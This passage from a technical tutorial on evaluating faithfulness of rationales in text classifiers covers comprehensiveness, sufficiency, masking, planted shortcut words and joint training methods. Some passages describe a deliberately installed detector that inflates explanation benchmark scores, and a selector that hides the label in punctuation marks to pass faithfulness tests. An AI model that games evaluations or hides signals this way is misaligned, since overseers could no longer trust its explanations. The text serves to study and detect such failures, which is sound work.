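comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Here is the restaurant review again, with invented probabilities:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" |
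|---|---|
| The full review | 0.92 |
| "The food was and the waiter but parking was easy" | 0.40 |
| "cold ignored us" | 0.88 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so both scores suggest that the marked words matter to this classifier. Computing these scores doesn't require the correct label or human highlights.

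A classifier that relies on "waiter" might also output 0.92 on the full review, but 0.88 without the marked words and 0.55 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.04 and sufficiency 0.37, even though the rationale and its token F1 are the same as before.

Reading the scores together helps, because each has a blind spot.

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
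| High | Near zero | The classifier depends on the marked words and needs little else |
| Near zero | Near zero | The marked words are enough, but other words can replace them |
| High | High | The classifier needs the marked words in combination with others |
| Near zero | High | The label depends mainly on unmarked words |

Replaceable words are common in long reviews. If a film review contains nine complaints and the head marks five, the other four may keep the label negative after the marked five are removed. Comprehensiveness is then close to zero even if the classifier used all nine.

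Both scores also depend on how many words the head marks. A head that marks the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency of zero, and its comprehensiveness is the full drop in the label's probability when the text is emptied. Raising the positive class weight can therefore improve the scores without making the head more faithful. DeYoung and colleagues avoid this by marking a fixed number of words, or by averaging the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Averaging works better on long texts, since 5% of the restaurant review is less than one word.

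### Comparing the fall with other words

A fall of 0.52 is hard to judge alone, because removing any three words might disrupt the classifier's prediction. The simplest comparison is to remove three random words, repeat this many times and average the results. In a short text, though, the random words will often include marked ones. The restaurant review has 286 possible sets of three words, and 166 of them contain at least one of "cold", "ignored" and "us". Drawing only from the unmarked words avoids this overlap. If removing three of those lowers the probability by 0.10 on average, removing the marked words has about five times the effect.

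DeYoung and colleagues included random scores when they compared three ways of scoring words for one BERT-based classifier of film reviews. AUPRC measures agreement with human highlights, and the other two columns are averages over the five shares of tokens.

| Word scores | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
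| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people and LIME worst, but the ranking is reversed for comprehensiveness. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, attention was barely better than random words as an explanation, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 compared with 0.034 and identical sufficiency. Training attention on human highlights doesn't necessarily help. Supervised Rational Attention matched the highlights much better than plain BERT but didn't improve comprehensiveness.

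A post-hoc method provides a harder comparison than random words. Suppose LIME picks "waiter", "cold" and "ignored" for the restaurant review, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.70. Then the rationale head has missed a word that matters more to the classifier than "us". If removing LIME's words causes a smaller fall than removing the head's, the head did better than LIME, but its rationale may still not be the best one available.

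Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show how far LIME's chosen words can be from the best set. They allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the classifier per text. A search that tried random sets of words and kept the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A search that kept improving its current set did even better, with a comprehensiveness up to 20.8 percentage points above LIME's. For the restaurant review, a builder can try all 286 sets. The fall from removing the head's set, divided by the largest fall from removing any set, is then a reasonable grade for that rationale.

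Using more than one post-hoc method also helps, because the methods often disagree. In an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance in a film review sentence, two gave it the lowest, and another put it in between.

### Texts unlike any in the training data

The main objection to both scores is that nobody would write "The food was and the waiter but parking was easy." The classifier's training data contained nothing like it, so the broken grammar, rather than the missing evidence, may have caused the fall to 0.40.

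Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a better argument. For a given trained classifier, removing the words did cause the fall. But training never taught the classifier how to treat a text with words removed, so its output depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every explanation then depends on the output for a token that was absent from the training data. The explanations therefore largely fail to reflect what the model learned, which is what people expect from them.

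In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited the problem to inflate a classifier's scores. They added a detector to a film review classifier that recognised whether an input was a full review, the marked words alone or the words left over. Full reviews went to the ordinary classifier. For marked words alone, the program gave the original label a probability of 1, and for leftover words it gave that label a probability of 0. The comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although no label or rationale for a full review had changed. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the detector, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

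Such a detector would have to be installed deliberately, but a team that trains its model to improve these two scores could get a milder version of the same behaviour without intending to. Users would never notice because they only submit full texts.

One response is to train the classifier on incomplete texts too, so that texts with words removed resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, left visible. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Comprehensiveness fell much more. On BoolQ, removing the best sets of tokens found by random search lowered the predicted label's probability by 55.8 points in an ordinary model, but by only 31.6 points in a model trained this way.

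Hase and colleagues take the difference as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the scores. That probably explains part of the difference, but training on incomplete texts also teaches a classifier to manage with whatever words remain, so the new model may actually depend less on any particular few. Its scores are informative about the new model, so a team that wants to rely on them should deploy that model.

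Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, set the same requirement. They left half of each training batch complete and masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in the other half. Across 16 datasets, the encoder RoBERTa did as well on complete texts as after ordinary training, though it needed about twice as many epochs. When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the specially trained ones did about as well as that guess, which is sensible when no words are visible. In a statistical test of the models' internal vectors, masked texts generally resembled the training data only after the special training.

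An older alternative is to remove the marked words from all the texts and retrain the classifier. Madsen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, that the pattern of removed words can reveal the label, and that the retrained model isn't the one people use.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the model on random masks. At test time, it draws random masks that depend on the explanation but resemble the ones from fine-tuning. This addresses a weakness in the simpler methods, where a head that marks 60% of a text creates a much emptier input than one that marks 10%.

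Hsia and colleagues remain unconvinced by such repairs. Familiar inputs remove one reason to distrust the scores, but nobody has shown that the repaired scores measure a model's reasoning. Still, a score with a known weakness seems better than relying on agreement with annotators, which doesn't involve the classifier.

A reviewer who can't retrain the classifier can at least remove words in a way that disrupts it less. Hase and colleagues found that replacing words with the mask token or blocking the model's attention to them reduced ordinary classifiers' accuracy the least. Setting the words' vectors to zero reduced it by up to 10.5 points more. Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores from deleting and masking, so the choice doesn't always matter. With any method, the reviewer should keep using the words marked in the full text, because the rationale head may mark different words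 once some are missing.

*Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns that masking-based scores can mislead when used to decide which of two models is more interpretable. If joint training raises comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.40, the new classifier may depend more on the marked words, or it may react more strongly to the removal of any words. Removing random words from both classifiers' inputs helps to separate these explanations.

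### Correcting for the classifier's default label

A classifier outputs some label even for an empty text, and this default affects both scores. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, correct for it with the null difference:

N = m(x) − m(empty text).

In terms of the two scores above, their normalised versions are

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

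normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / N.

Normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency are both limited to values between 0 and 1, and higher is better. If the restaurant classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.30 for an empty text, N is 0.62, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.84 and normalised sufficiency is 0.94. If it gives "negative" a probability of 0.85 for an empty text, N is only 0.07. The same raw sufficiency of 0.04 then becomes a normalised sufficiency of 0.43, because the classifier gives "negative" almost as high a probability for an empty text as for the marked words alone.

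Normalising sufficiency matters most for classes with nothing to mark. Carton and colleagues studied Wikipedia comments in which annotators had highlighted personal attacks. Raw sufficiency was very high for harmless comments because their rationales were usually empty and the classifier predicted "no attack" by default, but normalised sufficiency was much lower.

Their main experiment ran these tests on human highlights. With RoBERTa on six datasets, the highlights' average comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. A rationale head that copied the annotators perfectly would get the same scores. In one abusive comment, the annotators had missed a second attack, and removing the words they highlighted lowered the predicted label's probability by just 0.001. On five of the six datasets, the highlights alone also preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than those of logistic regression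 or random forests, which are simpler and mostly less accurate.

The scores kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so a builder should test the exact saved model that will be used. They should preferably test several training runs before claiming that one design is more faithful than another.

Carton and colleagues also removed a growing random share of the highlighted words and recalculated both scores. If the remaining highlights stay sufficient but quickly become less comprehensive, the words repeat the same evidence. If both scores barely change, many of the words are irrelevant, which could mean that a rationale head marks too much. If the remaining highlights quickly stop being sufficient but stay comprehensive, the words work only in combination. The highlights in film reviews mostly repeated each other, while those in reading comprehension depended more on each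 other.

### Sufficiency and learning from highlights

Sufficiency could also help in choosing training data, since highlighted words that are almost enough to predict the label should be easy to learn and helpful to the classifier. Kamp and colleagues tested this idea on six datasets. Four covered sentiment, hate speech, argument detection and sentence inference, and they made the other two by turning grammatical tagging and name recognition into text classification.

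They trained four models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) three times on each task. For each model and task, they measured the sufficiency of the human highlights, how well a token classifier learned to find them, and how much supervised attention improved the predicted labels.

Sufficiency was unrelated to how well the token classifiers performed. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency tended to gain more from supervised attention (the correlation was −0.49, negative because lower sufficiency scores are better), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance. The other models showed little or no relationship.

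Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the highlights alone did worst, with the tenth that had the lowest. Unexpectedly, BERT with supervised attention labeled the high-scoring texts correctly more often, by 62 percentage points on the task where supervision had helped most and by 15 on the task where it had helped least. The gaps were 75 and 38 points for GPT-Neo, but 1 and −7 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction, not how strong the highlights are, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

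Part of this pattern may come from how the score is calculated. The paper's illustration of the score uses the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted label. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.10 on the full text, the score can't be above 0.10. If it gives 0.92, the score can't be below −0.08. With two classes, any score above 0.5 must come from a text the classifier labeled correctly. The lack of a link with the token classifiers doesn't depend on this arithmetic, so a builder can still conclude that sufficiency can help test a finished model but is a poor guide to which highlights are worth training on.

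### Planting a shortcut

Removal tests can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows which words the classifier really used. Bastings and colleagues created a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. They copied some of the training texts, inserted a made-up word at a random position in each copy, and set the label by that word alone. The copies made the dataset 20% larger.

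They then checked that the model had learned to use the planted words. On test texts containing those words, BERT was right 99.9% of the time on average, while a BERT trained on the original data was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed. The planted word therefore determined the label, so a faithful method should rank it first. In harder versions, the word affects the label only if a second word is present, or the order of two planted words determines the label.

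Some popular post-hoc methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while one that earlier work had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. A team that wants to compare its rationale head with LIME or gradients should first check that those methods find the planted word.

To test a rationale head, the builder also has to choose token targets for the altered texts. If the planted word gets a target of 1, the head learns to mark it and the test is uninformative. A target of 0 imitates a real shortcut such as "waiter", which annotators would leave unmarked, but it trains the head to fail the test by leaving the planted word unmarked. Leaving the altered texts out of the token loss is the fairest choice, since the head then isn't trained on whether to mark the planted word.

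Suppose a test classifier has learned to treat the made-up word "zorp" as a sign of "positive", and adding it to the restaurant review switches the label to "positive". If the head still marks "cold", "ignored" and "us", it has missed the word that decided the label, and there is no reason to trust it to reveal subtler shortcuts. A parallel head will probably fail this way, because none of its training rewards it for marking the words the classifier uses. If the head does mark "zorp", the result is encouraging but limited, because the test model differs from the one in use and natural shortcuts are rarely so obvious.

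### Editing words and checking wrong labels

Editing a text avoids the masking objection, because the result can still be a normal sentence. The tester swaps unmarked words for others that shouldn't affect the label, then separately reverses the meaning of the marked words. The classifier that relies on "waiter" might respond like this (the probabilities are again invented):

| Edit | Probability of "negative" |
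|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| "waiter" becomes "server" | 0.58 |
| "parking" becomes "booking" | 0.91 |
| "cold" becomes "hot" and "ignored" becomes "welcomed" | 0.86 |

The large fall after a harmless change to "waiter" shows that the label depends on a word the head didn't mark. The small fall after the last edit shows that the marked words have little effect on the label, even when the edit turns them into praise for the restaurant. The opposite results would support the rationale, though only for the words the tester changed. A few hundred texts with one edit of each kind should be enough to show whether a problem is common.

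Texts that the classifier labels wrongly deserve a separate check. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 because of "easy", removing the marked words "cold", "ignored" and "us" might raise that probability to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then −0.25, so the rationale is evidence against the label. A faithful rationale would have a positive score even here, because removing the words that led to the mistake should lower the label's probability.

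An overall average can hide negative comprehensiveness on texts the classifier labels incorrectly. If comprehensiveness averages 0.40 on the 90% of texts with correct labels and −0.25 on the rest, the overall average is still 0.34. Carton and colleagues set negative values to zero, which would raise the average to 0.36 and hide the problem completely, so it is better to keep the negative values. They are also useful after release, because comprehensiveness requires only the predicted label. A live system can rerun the classifier without the marked words and warn the user when the score is negative.

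### Disturbing both heads at once

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied models that produce a label and a written explanation together. They point out that a large model trained on both tasks could learn both well without using the same information for each, so they tested whether the two outputs respond to the same changes in the input. They used versions of the language model T5 trained on commonsense questions and on sentence inference.

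In one test, researchers added random noise to the input vectors. If the noise changes the label while the explanation stays good, or makes the explanation worse while the label stays the same, the two can't be closely connected. The researchers measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped another model predict the correct answer. On one set of commonsense questions, label accuracy fell most steeply as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. On the other datasets, labels and explanations also broke down at similar noise levels.

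In another test, Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the input words that mattered most to the label, removed them and retrained the model. This harmed the explanations more than removing random words did. Removing the words that mattered most to the explanation also harmed the labels. They call these tests necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A connection between label and explanation is less surprising in their models than in models with parallel heads, because T5 writes the label first and can use it when writing the explanation.

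The noise test is easy to run on a rationale head but easy to pass, because both heads read the same encoder and strong noise damages both outputs even if each depends on different words. Failure would be more informative, because if moderate noise changes many labels while the rationales stay the same, the rationale head is probably marking familiar words such as "cold" whatever the classifier does.

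Masking one word at a time gives a more precise result. For each word, the tester records how much the label's probability and the other words' rationale probabilities change. If masking "waiter" changes the label's probability but not the rationale probabilities, the two heads use different information. If it changes both, the heads share some information, but "waiter" may still be missing from the rationale, because the rationale head could be using it only to identify "ignored" as a description of bad service.

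## Making the label depend on the marked words

If a parallel rationale head fails these tests, training it on more highlights won't help much, because that mainly makes it better at imitating annotators. A builder can instead hide the unmarked words from the classifier, train the classifier to rely on the marked words, or train the head to mark the words that the classifier already relies on.

### Hiding the unmarked words

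In an extract-then-classify model, a selector marks some words and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a model on beer reviews without any human highlights. Their selector gives each word a probability, as a rationale head does, and then randomly marks or skips each word according to that probability.

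Both parts learn from the same cost. Let zᵢ be 1 if the selector marks word i and 0 otherwise, y the reviewer's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and ŷ the rating predicted from the marked words. Then

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zᵢ + λ₂ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|.

The sparsity term adds λ₁ to the loss for every marked word. The continuity term adds λ₂ for every switch between marked and unmarked words, which favours marking phrases. Marking "cold", "ignored" and "us" in the restaurant review involves three words and four switches, so the loss is 3λ₁ + 4λ₂ plus the prediction error.

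Training should lower the average cost over all possible rationales, but the thirteen-word review already has 8,192 of them, and a beer review of average length has more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few rationales per review and estimate the selector's gradient by averaging

cost × (gradient of the log-probability of the drawn rationale).

Each training step makes the drawn rationales less likely in proportion to their cost, so cheap rationales gain on expensive ones.

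When predicting the rating for a beer's appearance, the best selector marked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that annotators had identified as about appearance. An attention model that marked 13% of the words reached 80.6%. This measure is lenient because it counts any word in the right sentence as correct and ignores the words that the selector missed.

### Why joint training often fails

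The two penalties are hard to balance. Suppose the correct rating for the restaurant review is 0, and the classifier predicts 0.5 from no words, 0.3 from "cold" alone, and 0.1 from either the three highlighted words or the whole review. The costs are then:

| Marked words | λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0.01 | λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0.05 | λ₁ = 0.06, λ₂ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "cold" | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
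| "cold", "ignored", "us" | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| All thirteen | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

Marking the three highlighted words gives the lowest total loss only in the first column. With a higher continuity penalty, marking everything gives the lowest loss, because a fully marked text has no switches. When both penalties are high, marking nothing does. Brinner and Zarrieß found that strengthening the continuity penalty in models of this kind quickly led the selector to mark all of the words or none.

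The selector and classifier can also reinforce each other's bad choices. Early in training, the selector may happen to mark "parking" in several negative reviews, and the classifier learns to predict 0.3 from it. The classifier has rarely seen "cold", so it still predicts 0.5 from that word. A sampled rationale containing only "cold" then has a higher loss than one containing only "parking", so the selector learns to mark "cold" even less often. Random sampling also adds noise to training, so results can vary a lot between runs.

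### Training the selector and classifier separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training with a method called FRESH:

1. They train an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts and use it only to score words, for instance by its attention weights or gradients.
2. They turn the scores into a rationale by taking either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
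3. They train a new classifier that only ever sees these rationales.

The word scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier, because the new classifier makes the final prediction. FRESH predicted labels better than jointly trained models and was easier to train. But the rationales can still be a lot for a person to check. For film reviews, Jain and colleagues kept 30% of the text, or about 218 words of an average review.

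In the second step, a builder can train a selector to predict which words to keep, instead of using the scores directly. Jain and colleagues point out that the selector's training targets can include human highlights. The selector is a rationale head, so it can use the weighted token loss unchanged. As in Carton and colleagues' models, the class weight matters more here than in a parallel design, because the classifier never receives a word that the selector misses. The classifier should train on the selector's marks, because it will receive those in use. Human highlights are cleaner, so a classifier trained on them would not have learned to handle the selector's mistakes.

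*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) uses this design for tweets with images from natural disasters. The first model has a rationale head and a classification head on a shared encoder. It also scores parts of the image by how well they match the marked words, so nobody has to annotate images. A second model then predicts the final label, such as "infrastructure damage" or "rescue effort", from the tweet with its unmarked words replaced by asterisks and the unmarked parts of its image blurred.

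Nguyen and colleagues' token loss gives each token the weight n/nⱼ, where n is the number of tokens in the tweet and nⱼ is the number with the same target as that token. In the restaurant review, highlighted words would get 13/3 and the others 13/10. The ratio of the two, 10/3, is the inverse-frequency weight, but it changes from text to text. One highlighted word among twenty would count 19 times as much as any other word, but if ten of the twenty were highlighted, all words would count equally. The token loss has a weight of only 0.09 in the joint objective, but they add up the token losses instead of averaging them, so for a text of thirteen tokens this corresponds to a λ of about 1.2.

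The system reached a label macro-F1 of 0.822 and a token F1 of 0.826. The best model without rationales had a macro-F1 of 0.834, so the design seems to lower macro-F1 only slightly. However, only 9 of the 955 test tweets belong to the class "affected individuals", whose F1 counts for a fifth of macro-F1, so one or two tweets could account for the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much macro-F1 fell when they removed the marked content (0.514) and when they kept only that content (0.072). ERASER's scores measure falls in probability, so they aren't comparable with these. The second figure is also puzzling. If 0.822 is the score for marked content alone, as the design implies, complete tweets would score 0.894, well above every other model in the paper. If it is instead the score for complete tweets, the marked content alone scores only 0.750.

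### A comma for negative and a full stop for positive

In an extract-then-classify model, the classifier can use only the marked words. But the selector reads the whole text, and its choice of words can signal to the classifier which label to predict.

With punctuation, the restaurant review reads "The food was cold and the waiter ignored us, but parking was easy." Suppose the selector uses the full text to classify the review as negative, then marks only the comma as the rationale. In positive reviews it marks only the full stop. The classifier soon learns that a comma means negative and a full stop means positive, so its label is correct whenever the selector's classification is.

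This code gives a lower training loss than marking the three highlighted words. With both penalties at 0.01 and a perfect prediction, the loss is 0.03 for the comma (one word and two switches) and 0.08 for the three words. The code also passes the removal tests. The comma alone gives the same label with the same confidence, so sufficiency is perfect. Removing the comma leaves a text with a full stop, which the classifier labels positive, so comprehensiveness is also excellent.

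Anyone who reads the rationale will notice that something is wrong, and its token F1 is zero. A subtler code is much harder to notice. The selector might classify the review as negative because of "waiter" and then mark "cold". If it had classified the review as positive, it would have marked "easy". Either rationale would sensibly justify its label, but the label would depend on "waiter", which the selector never marks.

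Brinner and Zarrieß describe two partial remedies from earlier work. In one, the selector and classifier share an encoder, so that both respond to similar features. The other adds a third model that predicts the label from the unmarked words, and penalises the selector when that prediction is correct. If the selector marks only the comma, the third model can still predict the label from "cold" and "ignored", so the selector has to mark those words too.

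Training the selector on human highlights also penalizes a punctuation code. Annotators don't highlight commas, so marking one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6 to the token loss. If the two models are trained separately, the classifier's success no longer affects the selector, so training doesn't reward a code. But accidental patterns can remain. For example, if the selector marks more words in negative reviews than in positive ones, the classifier can learn to predict the label from the number of marked words. The asterisks in Nguyen and colleagues' tweets would also show it where the marked words had been.

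A developer can check for such patterns by replacing each word with a symbol that shows only whether it was marked, then training a small classifier to predict the label from the symbols. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the pattern of marks reveals the label. To catch the subtler code, the developer can change "waiter" to "server" in the full text and see whether the selector marks different words.

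### Misleading sentences

A model that ignores irrelevant text should be harder to mislead. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by inserting a sentence that might confuse the model but didn't change the correct answer. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review. They put the sentence at the start or the end of each text and averaged the results. The table shows scores before and after the insertion for BERT with the full text, BERT with a parallel rationale head, and an extract-then-classify model with and without human highlights. Scores are F1 for SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and accuracy for the other tasks.

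| Task | Full text | Full text, parallel head | Extract-then-classify | Extract-then-classify, human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 to 77.9 | 91.9 to 77.1 | 87.8 to 82.6 | 90.2 to 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 to 63.0 | 71.5 to 64.0 | 65.4 to 63.6 | 68.7 to 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 to 59.1 | 87.0 to 57.3 | 77.1 to 56.5 | 86.5 to 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 to 59.5 | not tried | 93.8 to 88.0 | not tried |
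| Hotel reviews | 99.5 to 79.3 | not tried | 94.0 to 59.3 | not tried |

Chen and colleagues conclude that extract-then-classify models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less. But some of these models also start with lower scores. After the change, the model without highlights scores clearly higher than full-text BERT only on FEVER and the beer reviews. It scores about the same on MultiRC, lower on SQuAD and much lower on the hotel reviews.

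The hotel model failed because its selector reacted to single words. The model was trained to judge cleanliness, and when the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the selector marked the adjective 98.5% of the time. The classifier then received the adjective without the word "car".

Hiding text had lowered accuracy on unaltered texts, and human highlights recovered much of the loss, especially on SQuAD, where F1 rose from 77.1 to 86.5. But the highlights also made the selector more likely to mark the inserted sentence. On MultiRC, it marked that sentence 58.7% of the time with highlights and 35.8% without. The inserted sentences for these tasks imitate the wording of the question or claim, and the selector had probably learned from the highlights that similar wording is a sign of evidence.

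Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and training the selector not to mark them. On FEVER, accuracy on the altered texts rose from 81.4% to 86.1% for the extract-then-classify model with highlights, but only from 77.1% to 78.7% for BERT with a parallel head. With a parallel head, the classifier still reads a misleading sentence even if the head learns to leave it unmarked.

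### Rewarding faithfulness in the loss

A classifier can also keep reading the full text if its training makes it depend on the marked words. In *UNIREX*, Aaron Chan and colleagues add two losses based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the joint objective:

L = L_label + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_highlights.

L_highlights is a token loss on human highlights. For the other two, write C(x) for the classification loss on the full text, C(r) for the loss on the marked words alone, and C(x without r) for the loss on what remains when those words are gone. With margins m_c and m_s,

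L_comp = max(−m_c, C(x) − C(x without r)) + m_c

L_suff = max(−m_s, C(r) − C(x)) + m_s.

L_comp falls as the classifier gets worse at predicting the label without the marked words, and the margin limits how far it can fall. L_suff falls as the classifier gets better at predicting the label from the marked words alone.

In the earlier removal example, the classifier that used the marked words gave "negative" a probability of 0.92 for the full review, 0.40 without those words and 0.88 with only those words. If both margins are 1, L_comp is 0.17 and L_suff is 1.04. The classifier that relied on "waiter" gave probabilities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.55, so its losses are higher, at 0.96 and 1.51. An ordinary classification loss would be the same for both classifiers because both gave the full review 0.92.

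The program marks a fixed share of the highest-scoring words. This step has no useful gradient, so the two faithfulness losses can't directly train the layer that scores the words. That layer learns only from the annotators' highlights, so it keeps marking what annotators would mark. The losses instead train the classifier, and the shared encoder if there is one, so the classifier learns to use the marked words.

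The table shows results for classifying the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews. The last three rows show results when the faithfulness losses are applied to word scores that the model didn't learn.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, gradient-based rationales | 93.8 | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Labels and highlights, separate encoders | 94.9 | 0.142 | 0.255 |
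| All losses, separate encoders | 93.8 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| All losses, shared encoder | 93.7 | 0.302 | 0.113 |
| Faithfulness losses, human highlights | 93.8 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Faithfulness losses, inverted highlights | 93.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Faithfulness losses, random scores | 94.1 | 0.171 | 0.327 |

Training on highlights alone barely changed comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Adding the faithfulness losses roughly doubled comprehensiveness and lowered sufficiency by a third or more, and accuracy barely fell. The rationales also stayed close to human highlights, with an AUPRC of 0.858 for separate encoders and 0.826 for a shared one. With highlights on only 0.5% of the training sentences, or about 35, AUPRC was still around 0.75.

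In the row for inverted highlights, the "rationale" ranked the words that annotators had not highlighted above those they had, yet its comprehensiveness was about the same as for real highlights. A classifier can lower L_comp by becoming unsure whenever certain words are missing, whatever those words are. Sufficiency did distinguish the two, so comprehensiveness alone is not reliable evidence after this kind of training. The training rewards both removal scores, and Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can exploit them. Tests that swap words in ordinary sentences are therefore better evidence than another removal test.

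The method also adds training time. Each share of marked words requires running the classifier two more times on each text, so five shares require ten extra passes. Accuracy on unfamiliar text may suffer too. On Amazon product reviews, the model with a shared encoder was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an ordinary classifier, though its results varied widely between runs. With separate encoders, accuracy was 89.4%.

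### Marking what the classifier already uses

Brinner and Zarrieß keep the classifier's task the same and train the word scores to explain the classifier. Their model outputs a separate set of word scores, called a mask, for each class. A value near 1 means that the word supports that class.

To favour phrases, each word also influences its neighbours. The model gives word i a score sᵢ and a reach ρᵢ, and the mask value of word j is

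mⱼ = σ(Σ sᵢ exp(−(i − j)² / ρᵢ)).

If "ignored" has a score of 3 and a reach of 3, it adds 2.15 to the total for "us". If nothing else affects "us", its mask value is 0.90, even though its own score is zero. Spreading scores to nearby words in this way avoids the continuity penalty, which easily leads the model to mark every word or none.

The program then makes two altered copies of the text for the correct class. In the first, each word's input vector is a mixture of the original vector and an uninformative padding vector. The mask value sets the original's share, so a word with a mask value of 0.9 keeps 90% of its vector. The second copy reverses the shares, so it keeps what the first removed. Both copies go through the same model, which should predict the correct class from the first copy and give that class a low probability for the second. Further penalties keep the masks small and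 smooth. Because the mixing is gradual, training needs no random sampling.

The losses on the altered copies adjust the masks but don't train the model to classify those copies. Brinner and Zarrieß want the rationales to explain the classification, not determine it. If the classifier learned from the rationales, the two could develop a code or keep reinforcing a bad choice, and the masks would always explain a slightly outdated classifier. Here, marking only the comma would fail because a classifier trained on full reviews has never learned that a lone comma means negative. Training the masks can still change the classifier indirectly, though, because the masks and labels share an encoder.

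These results are for film reviews and come from the 2025 version of the paper. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over rationales of 5% to 95% of the text, so they aren't comparable with the figures from *UNIREX*. Shapley sampling is related to SHAP and adds the words in many random orders.

| Method | Label F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on human highlights | 0.980 | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.001 |
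| LIME | 0.965 | 0.379 | 0.603 | 0.005 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.442 | 0.827 | −0.029 |
| Extract-then-classify, as in Lei and colleagues | 0.930 | 0.516 | 0.210 | −0.024 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.975 | 0.567 | 0.851 | −0.029 |

Their model matches or beats Shapley sampling on both faithfulness scores, and it needs one pass instead of hundreds. It also agrees fairly well with annotators, although it never saw their highlights. The extract-then-classify model scores lower on comprehensiveness than random words, which score 0.238. Its marked words are enough to predict the label, but so are many of the words it left out. *UNIREX* points out that hiding the unmarked words can guarantee sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

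The model trained on human highlights does fairly well on film reviews, perhaps because people and classifiers use many of the same words to judge them. On abstracts about invasive species, where the model had to identify the scientific hypothesis, its comprehensiveness was only 0.396, against 0.697 for Brinner and Zarrieß's model. It did better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.005 against 0.088.

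The method's effect on accuracy is less clear. On the abstracts, the 2024 conference version reports a label F1 of 0.710, compared with 0.748 for an ordinary classifier. The 2025 version reports 0.777 for the method and 0.776 for the ordinary classifier. The dataset has only 954 abstracts, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute such differences largely to variation between training runs. Training takes longer because it needs the extra passes and the masks take more epochs to learn than the labels.

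The main weakness comes from not training the classifier on altered texts. As Hase and colleagues argue, the classifier's output on half-blanked reviews partly depends on accidents of training, so the masks may partly reflect those accidents. A builder could apply Hase and colleagues' remedy by adding randomly blanked copies of the training texts to the classification loss. Random blanks can't encode the label, because they don't depend on it. Brinner and Zarrieß did not try this combination.

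### Choosing a remedy

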